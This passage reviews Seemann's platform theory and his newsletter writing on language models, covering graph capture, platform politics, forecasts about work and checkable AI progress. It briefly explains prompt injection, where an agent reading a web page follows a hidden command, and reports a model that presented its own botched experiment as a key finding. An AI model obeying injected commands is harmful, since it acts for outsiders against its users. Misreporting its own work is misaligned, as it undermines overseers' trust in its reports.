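| I | Infrastructure | Built-in categories and standards | The genders a profile offers |
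| I | Access | Who may take part | Blocking an account |
| I | Query | What users find | The order of search results |
| II | Interface | What users see and can do | The buttons and space in an app |
| II | Connection | Individual connections | Inserting an advertisement |
| II | Graph | The network of relations as a whole | The record of who knows whom |

The infrastructure regime is the least conspicuous. American engineers designed the ASCII character set in the 1960s for English, with 128 characters and no umlauts. Almost every computer adopted it, and the system of internet addresses was built on it. For decades nobody could register a domain with an "ö", though no one had set out to exclude German. By contrast, when Facebook introduced more than 50 gender options in 2014, the change caused a public argument because it made the company's choice of categories visible.

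Seemann draws on the scholars Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso for his concept of the access regime. They define property as the right to benefit from a thing and access as the ability to do so. Microsoft had to rely on rights, because once a customer had a copy of Windows, the company could do little about further copies except go to court, whereas Facebook can close a user's account.

Twitter shows why level II control matters for business. It grew quickly because outside programmers could build their own apps for it, but this openness also kept it from earning money. In 2010 it began selling advertisements inside the stream of messages, but many people read that stream in apps that could leave out the advertisements or show their own. One start-up, UberMedia, bought up such apps until it handled up to 20 percent of Twitter's use. Twitter bought a popular app itself, restricted outside access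 in 2012 and again in 2015 and 2018, and announced its first profit in 2017.

The levels are less distinct than they appear in the table. Seemann assigns the ranking of a news feed to level I and the secret suppression of a user's posts to level II, but the effect is the same for a user whose posts sink to the bottom of every feed.

Control also creates responsibility, which ended Napster. In July 2000 its lawyers cited a 1984 judgment that had allowed Sony to sell video recorders even though people used them to copy films. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected the comparison because Sony lost control of a recorder when it sold it, whereas Napster could search its own index for illegal files and block the users who offered them. Seemann attributes her ruling to the federal appeals court, though Patel sat in the district court below it. But he is right that her reasoning shows the difference between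 an interface platform and a service platform.

### Graph capture

Seemann argues that platforms compete for control of graphs, in the mathematical sense of a set of points and the links between them. He calls taking over an existing network of relations *Graphnahme*, or graph capture, a word that echoes *Landnahme*, the German for the seizure of land. With this concept, Seemann shifts attention from market share to relationships, which others have usually built.

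Seemann pictures platforms as stacked in layers, and he divides the strategies into horizontal and vertical ones. A horizontal strategy targets a rival on the same layer. Compaq, for example, copied the IBM interface and gained access to all the programs and customers that IBM had attracted. Vertical strategies reach into the layer above or below. Microsoft used its control of the operating system to capture the web by installing its browser on every Windows computer, and by the early 2000s the browser had 96 percent of the market. UberMedia tried something similar from the layer above Twitter by buying the apps through which people used it.

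Napster's capture required unusually few resources because the record companies had spent decades putting music into people's homes, and the compact disc had made it digital. Napster's software turned those collections into a single searchable catalogue without the company owning a song. An early strategy paper, probably by co-founder Sean Parker, proposed stalling the record companies, building up the user base and then using it to force them into a deal. Parker expected that Sony and EMI could hardly ignore four or five million people online at the same time.

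The record companies sued Napster. Napster had captured the relations between listeners and songs, but the companies still held the copyright, and the court ruled that the copyright took precedence. Capture therefore gives a platform a strong position only if the law lets it keep what it has taken. Seemann compares Uber with Napster because Uber often disregarded local rules when entering a city, though Uber took this risk with more success.

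### Platforms as political actors

A company that controls relations between millions of people has to make political decisions. Seemann considers platforms a distinct form of social organisation, alongside markets, states and firms. Platforms bring people together as a market does and make rules as a government does. He describes Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as one of the most powerful politicians in the world, with 2.2 billion users under his rules.

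The chapter on platform politics begins with interdependence and then divides the subject into policy areas, like the departments of a government. Internal policy concerns order among a platform's own users. Napster faced this problem when its chat turned abusive, and Twitter put off dealing with it for years while trolls and Nazis drove other users away. Community guidelines serve as laws, but the company both writes them and decides who has broken them.

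External policy covers dealings with states and other outside powers. The telephone company AT&T conducted it long before the internet. In 1908, when American politicians wanted to break up the company, its president Theodore Vail argued that a telephone became more valuable as the number of people it could reach grew. He used this network effect to defend a monopoly under the slogan "One System, one Policy, Universal Service". The episode supports Seemann's warning to the Bundestag that regulation can strengthen a platform, since a state that wants universal service has a reason to protect whoever provides it.

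Security policy covers conflicts over surveillance, attack and defence. The NSA tapped the platforms for user data, while Apple promised encryption that would keep out even intelligence services. Protesters in Hong Kong used platforms to track police movements, and right-wing extremists in the German security forces used Telegram chats to draw up lists of politicians to kill. A platform's decision about encryption affects a state's ability to watch and protect its citizens.

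The comparison with government is limited because a platform can expel people but cannot imprison them, and a court can close the platform itself, as happened to Napster. Seemann's theory is compatible with this, since it attributes a platform's power to people's dependence on the connections it offers. It is less helpful in explaining how that power compares with a state's power to impose its laws by force.

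### Beyond capitalism or deeper into it

In the last theoretical chapter, Seemann considers whether platforms lead out of capitalism or intensify it. He discusses a "digital postcapitalism" first, then a "digital hypercapitalism", and ends with an "interregnum", Gramsci's word for a time when an old order is dying and a new one cannot yet be born.

Music provides evidence for both answers. Napster let anyone get recordings for free, and for a while property rights in them seemed unenforceable. Twenty years later the industry earned almost as much as before, mainly from streaming. In Seemann's summary, Napster took the industry's property, and Spotify then took the listeners' property and gave them access instead. Subscribers have to keep paying for that access, whereas people who own records can play them for as long as the discs last.

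Technical control now serves many of the purposes that property law used to serve, which supports the postcapitalist reading. A scooter rental operator, for example, can prevent customers from ending a ride outside a permitted zone, and so keep charging them, without going to court. But the operator still collects the money, and Spotify still has to license its songs from the companies that own them. Owners enforce their claims in a new way, but ownership and profit remain, so the hypercapitalist reading is stronger on this evidence.

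### Reception and possible tests

Soziopolis, a German online journal for the social sciences, reviewed the book under the title *Kontrollierte Verbindungen* (2022), "Controlled connections", a title that joins the two halves of the theory. The book's breadth is its main attraction and its main difficulty. Seemann wanted a theory that economists, sociologists and computer scientists could all use, and he describes it as a theory of "affordances", meaning the uses that a technology suggests without enforcing them. For example, the printing press made the Reformation more likely to succeed but did not cause it. A single contrary case cannot refute such a claim unless somebody first states how much more likely the technology made the outcome, and compared with what.

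Seemann's treatment of streaming services shows how his theory can avoid being tested. Disney+ seems to be a counterexample, since its customers come for films that the company owns and gain little from one another. Seemann includes it by counting fictional characters as participants, and calls the service a Facebook for superheroes. Copyright explains Disney's position more simply. If any stock of attractive goods creates a network effect, a well-filled bookshop has one too, so the concept no longer separates platforms from other businesses.

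Other parts of the book do yield testable claims. One is that a service platform needs level II control to make money. A large service would be evidence against this if it stayed profitable for years while most people used it through other companies' apps, without paying for that access. Twitter's history fits the claim but proves little by itself, because the company's profits remained modest even after it regained control.

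The theory also implies that access providers should be easier to displace than platform owners, because an access provider's customers can switch and still reach the same people and content. Microsoft's browser lost its 96 percent market share to Firefox and later Chrome, while the web continued. If owners of closed networks lost their users just as easily to newcomers with better technology, network power would explain much less than Seemann believes.

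His broadest claim, that platform power is the source of the companies' wealth and political influence, is the hardest to check. Money can also create platform power, as when investors pay for years of free service to attract users. A fair test would compare platforms with similar funding but different degrees of network power and control. Seemann instead offers histories, most of them about companies that became famous. In the epilogue, however, he applies the theory to Spotify and makes ten predictions.

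## Language models and the Krasse Links newsletter

Seemann soon applied the concepts of *Die Macht der Plattformen* to ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, a year and a half after the book. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. In 2023 and 2024 he wrote three texts on how such models would affect public opinion and jobs, and on what they reveal about thinking. Much of his later writing on AI is in his newsletter, Krasse Links.

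### Capturing language

In *Die Graphnahme der Sprache* ("The graph capture of language"), Seemann (2023) argued that language models would change the struggle over hegemony, Gramsci's term for rule through common sense. The text is a two-page talk outline dated 16 April 2023.

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences are speech acts, which do something instead of describing something, as when a registrar declares a couple married. Following Austin, Judith Butler and Jacques Derrida, Seemann argues that people set or renew meanings whenever they speak, so they fight over hegemony mainly in everyday language. In his view, language models automate speech acts.

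He then applies graph capture, a concept from his platform theory. A company captures a network of relations by reproducing it in its own technical system, where the company can work with it. Language is also a network, made of words and their connections, and Seemann's central claim is that ChatGPT has captured it. He expected the consequences to spread as companies built such models into word processors, email programs and search engines, and he compared the effect on cultural struggles to gunpowder's effect on war.

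Seemann predicted that mainstream models would entrench established ways of thinking, because they learn from existing texts. He expected political groups to fight openly over the training data and the rules for what a model may say, and some to try to manipulate models in secret. He thought others would build openly political models, but that few people would find them useful.

"Capture" is too strong a word for this. Facebook can cut people off from their friends by closing their accounts, but OpenAI can't stop anyone from speaking German. Several companies have also trained models on much the same texts without taking language away from each other. But the owner of a popular model controls the wording it suggests to millions of people, many of whom will accept it without much thought. That could give the owner a lot of influence, which researchers could measure by checking whether people's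 phrasing and opinions become more alike when they write with a model's help.

### Forecasts about work

Five months later the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade union confederation, published his study of AI and work, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Large Language Models, ChatGPT und die Arbeitswelt der Zukunft* (Seemann, 2023), as Working Paper 304. Seemann reviewed the literature and collected no new data. He considered the research on job losses thin. The forecasts he discussed included one from Goldman Sachs that automation could eliminate a quarter of jobs in the United States and Europe.

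*Ein Job für die KI* (2023), an article in the foundation's magazine Böckler Impuls, summarised his conclusions. He expected language models to threaten the existence of some occupations, including call centre agents, translators and editors of gossip magazines. Builders, caretakers, nurses and doctors would use AI much like any other new software. The largest group, which included people in the media, teaching, administration and consulting, would keep their jobs, but the work would change radically.

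Seemann expected managers to introduce the models to save time and staff, and employees to use them with or without permission. Anyone who had got ahead by writing well would lose that advantage. He also worried about surveillance. Older software could count keystrokes, but a language model could be used to assess how carefully someone writes emails or how many ideas they produce per page. He advised unions to press for early laws against this, and to remind employers that they were making themselves dependent on AI suppliers.

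These forecasts date from a time when GPT-4 was the most advanced model and people mostly used such systems to answer questions and draft texts. Seemann has since changed his mind about translators, whom he had placed in the threatened group rather than the changed one. In November 2026 he wrote that they, like programmers, had kept their jobs but become editors of what machines produce.

### Language and thought

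The third text, *Thicket of meanings* (2024), takes up the dispute over whether language models are intelligent. Some researchers saw a "spark" of general intelligence in them, while others called them "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability. Seemann proposed first working out how language and thought are related. The German magazine Human printed a shorter version of the text.

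He starts with Derrida's view that signs refer only to other signs. Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary finds more words to look up. A language model works with a similar network. During training it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which gives the word a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Words that people use in similar ways end up close together, and directions in the space can carry meaning. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen".

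Seemann describes a text as a route through this space. The user's prompt is the first stretch, and the model extends it in a plausible direction. He explains the models' apparent reasoning in the same way, borrowing the word "programs" from the AI researcher François Chollet. Algebra and interpreting poems both follow patterns that a model can learn from texts and apply to new cases. People also think in such patterns, mostly without noticing, so Seemann hopes that studying the models will reveal them, which he calls the chance of a "new enlightenment". He does not equate the two kinds of thinking, since a model lacks the emotional, social and bodily side of meaning.

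The argument shows that text contains much more usable structure than many people had assumed. But it gives little support to Derrida, because the people who wrote the training texts were often describing the world. A model may learn from sentences alone that ice melts in the sun, but people wrote those sentences because ice melts.

Seemann returned to the question in Krasse Links No 93, where he discussed a method by Jack Morris and Rishi Jha that translates positions in one model's space into positions in another's. Some researchers attribute such similarities to models converging on the same picture of reality. Seemann thinks the models resemble each other because they have all recorded similar uses of words. Comparing text models cannot show which explanation is right, since both predict the same result. A model trained only on images would be a better test, because if its space matched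 a text model's, similar word use could not be the reason.

### How Krasse Links works

The newsletter probably began in 2023, since issue 15 dealt with that December's dispute over awarding the Hannah Arendt Prize to the writer M. Gessen. In each issue, Seemann collects articles, videos and podcasts, quotes them at length and interprets them in his own terms. He opens with a mock instruction to the reader that strings together the issue's key words. The newsletter is no longer strictly weekly. Issue 93 came out in the week of the American midterm elections in November 2026, and issue 94 followed two to three weeks later.

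Paying readers can listen to most issues in an AI-generated voice modelled on someone called Ali. There is also a podcast about each issue and a question-and-answer session on the streaming site Twitch.

The newsletter is free to read, and Seemann asks readers to set up a monthly bank transfer. He received €499.21 in September 2026 and €525.21 in October, about a third of the €1,500 a month he says he needs. Supporters who crowdfunded his first book paid once for a single product, whereas he has to persuade newsletter readers to keep paying for something they can get for free.

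### The path model

Over the years, Seemann has developed a vocabulary in the newsletter that he calls the path model. A path is any course that a person, company or state is on or could take. Its fallback is the next best course, which he calls the BATNA, a negotiators' abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The gap between them is what someone would lose by having to switch. Seemann uses this gap to describe value, risk, dependence and power. If a company can replace a supplier quickly and lose little, the gap is small and the supplier has little power over it.

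The gap between a path and its alternatives can grow even if the path stays the same. When war blocked oil and gas from the Persian Gulf in 2026, Europe's alternatives to American gas got worse, so sellers could charge more. Seemann therefore defines sovereignty as not having to take a particular path.

He also distinguishes three layers of reality: material facts, what people expect, and what they expect others to expect. Network power works mainly through the third layer. When somebody used the AI model Claude to recreate Adobe's design programs and gave the copies away, Seemann doubted that this would harm Adobe much. The code had become easy to replace, but file formats, practised routines and colleagues who used the same software still tied customers to Adobe.

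His most detailed recent example concerns Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. In autumn 2026 Nvidia dismissed him over a personal scandal and took him back eleven days later. The company lost 1.1 trillion dollars in market value when he left and gained a trillion when he returned. The Financial Times compared Huang with Colette Kress, the finance chief who stood in for him, and asked how much better a manager can be than his replacement. It thought a figure near 1.1 trillion absurd.

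In the path model, Huang's leadership is the path, Kress's is the fallback, and the trillion is the gap between them. Seemann accepts the number but attributes it to the risks that investors allow Huang to take. He thinks Kress may well be more competent than Huang, but investors would never allow a salaried manager to take the same risks as an entrepreneur. Nvidia helps finance its own customers, for example, with the chips they buy as security, and this keeps money circulating through the AI industry. Seemann adds that surviving the scandal made Huang even more creditworthy.

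The share price does not establish that people pay for permission as well as for skill, though the idea is interesting. Investors were also reacting to a public fight at the top of the company and to political pressure for Huang's return, and these influences cannot be separated using a single event. If the scandal had made Huang more creditworthy, one would expect Nvidia's shares to have gained more on his return than they lost on his departure, but they gained slightly less.

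Much of the model restates what economists call opportunity cost, the value of the best option a person gives up. It is useful for getting people to ask what the alternative is and who controls it, but less useful as a measurement, because the gap between Huang and Kress depends on what investors imagined each of them would do.

### Gaza and other subjects

The newsletter covers many subjects, including the war with Iran, interest rates, copyright and the power of the dollar. The war in Gaza and the German debate about it take up a large part of recent issues. Seemann has called Israel's conduct a genocide since issue 29, in 2024. Israel rejects the accusation, and the International Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

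He analyses the German debate as a case of hegemony, which he now defines through the third layer. A view is hegemonic when everyone expects everyone else to hold it, whether or not they do. For instance, German schools treat Goethe's *Faust* as common knowledge, though he suspects more pupils have read *Twilight*. In his account, support for Israel is hegemonic in German politics and the media, and dissenters risk losing their standing.

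His main example in autumn 2026 was Vanessa Emde, a member of Berlin's state parliament whom the Left Party excluded from its parliamentary group during coalition talks. Critics accused her of antisemitism related to Israel. Seemann, who belongs to the party, defended her and traced the accusation to her statement that people have a right to exist but states do not. He conceded that he had not researched the case deeply.

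The theory is hard to test with a case like this. Seemann took Emde's exclusion as proof that the hegemony was still intact, but he also wrote that a hegemony that has to make public examples of people is already finished. If both exclusion and tolerance can count as signs of collapse, the theory does not predict which will happen.

He also connects Gaza with AI. In No 94 he discussed the architect Eyal Weizman's review of *NAZA*, a film about the Israeli army's targeting software. One program, Lavender, estimated from phone data whether someone belonged to Hamas. Defenders of the army argue that calculating civilian deaths in advance shows an effort to limit them. Seemann objects that a number makes a moral decision look like arithmetic, so that nobody feels responsible for it.

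### AI companies and the dangers they sell against

In 2023 Seemann warned that employers would come to depend on AI suppliers, and he has since broadened this into a criticism of the industry. He argues that its few large companies borrow so much for data centres that they push up interest rates for everyone else. Goldman Sachs expected the largest operators to issue a record 420 billion dollars of debt in 2027. Seemann thinks the companies' need for money also explains why investors wanted Huang back.

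Following an article by Zeb Larson in Fast Company, Seemann compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Mafia bosses who sell protection. Both companies warn loudly that AI makes serious cyberattacks easier, search for flaws in other people's software and offer their own models as the remedy. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, explained in a podcast that such attacks used to require rare skills, which AI now gives to amateurs. In the path model, attacking systems has become easier while keeping them safe has become harder.

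The companies do profit from a danger their models have increased. But the Mafia carries out the attacks it offers to prevent, whereas most of these flaws are old mistakes by other programmers. Stamos himself said the systems had never been secure. If OpenAI stopped looking for flaws in open-source software, attackers could still find them. The accusation would be stronger if a company withheld a fix from those who did not pay.

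Seemann also sees a technical reason why AI systems are hard to protect. Alan Turing's universal machine of 1936 stored its instructions on the same tape as its data, and programmers have been trying to keep the two apart ever since. A processor can mark part of its memory as data that it must not execute, but there is no comparable way to separate instructions from data in language. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, may read a web page for information and follow a command hidden in it.

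### Can AI progress only where answers can be checked?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for more than 160 years. In No 94 Seemann still called the problem only probably solved, but he used the proof to explain what he considers the limit of current AI. Drawing on an article by Eryk Salvaggio, he argued that models improve where a computer can check their answers. Developers let a model attempt many problems and reinforce whatever led to a correct result. This works for programming, hacking and parts of mathematics, but not for questions without a clear answer.

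Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Seemann is right that Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. He also says that people can judge this only once somebody understands the proof, but they need to understand only the definitions and the statement, which are far shorter.

He then turns to Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, one could build a second program that uses it to check whether a given program would stop when run on its own code. The second program then runs forever if the given program would stop, and stops if it would not. Run on its own code, the second program would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the first program cannot exist.

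The same holds for proofs. A computer can check any finished proof, but no method can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. Seemann compares this to AI agents that keep pursuing dead ends, and concludes that the machine can find but cannot give up. He calls the comparison a metaphor, and it works only as one. Anyone can tell a search to stop after a thousand attempts or forty hours. The theorem only shows that no rule can always stop a search in exactly the right cases, and people have no such rule either. A mathematician who has failed to find a proof for ten years cannot tell from that alone whether one exists.

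Salvaggio cites evidence that agents are bad at giving up in practice. Researchers gave agents questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they did not change course when an approach had clearly failed.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results on eight AI research tasks. At least two human experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. A separate AI programmer wrote all the code, so that only the choice of experiments and the conclusions counted. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

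This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents cannot learn from failed attempts. But it fits Seemann's main claim, since every task came with a quick and reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the score from two older models on four of the tasks. Both became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Still, Opus 5.0 was about nine times as efficient as its predecessor Opus 4.5 without the score, compared with eight times with it. Some of the skill that models acquire on checkable tasks thus seems to carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

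The study also found weaknesses that Seemann would recognise. The strongest experts first measured how much their results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas the model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also seldom abandoned an idea halfway. But when Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it often wrote down in advance when it would stop one. Neither the 540 model solutions they classified nor the experts' solutions contained a truly new component.

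Seemann finds more support in the work of the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

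Automatic checking does not guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently devised. The models could measure every improvement and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gain. Seemann's rule explains well where AI has advanced fastest. But it would fail as a limit on what AI can do if models that had learned mainly from checkable problems began to meet Epoch's standard on open-ended research.
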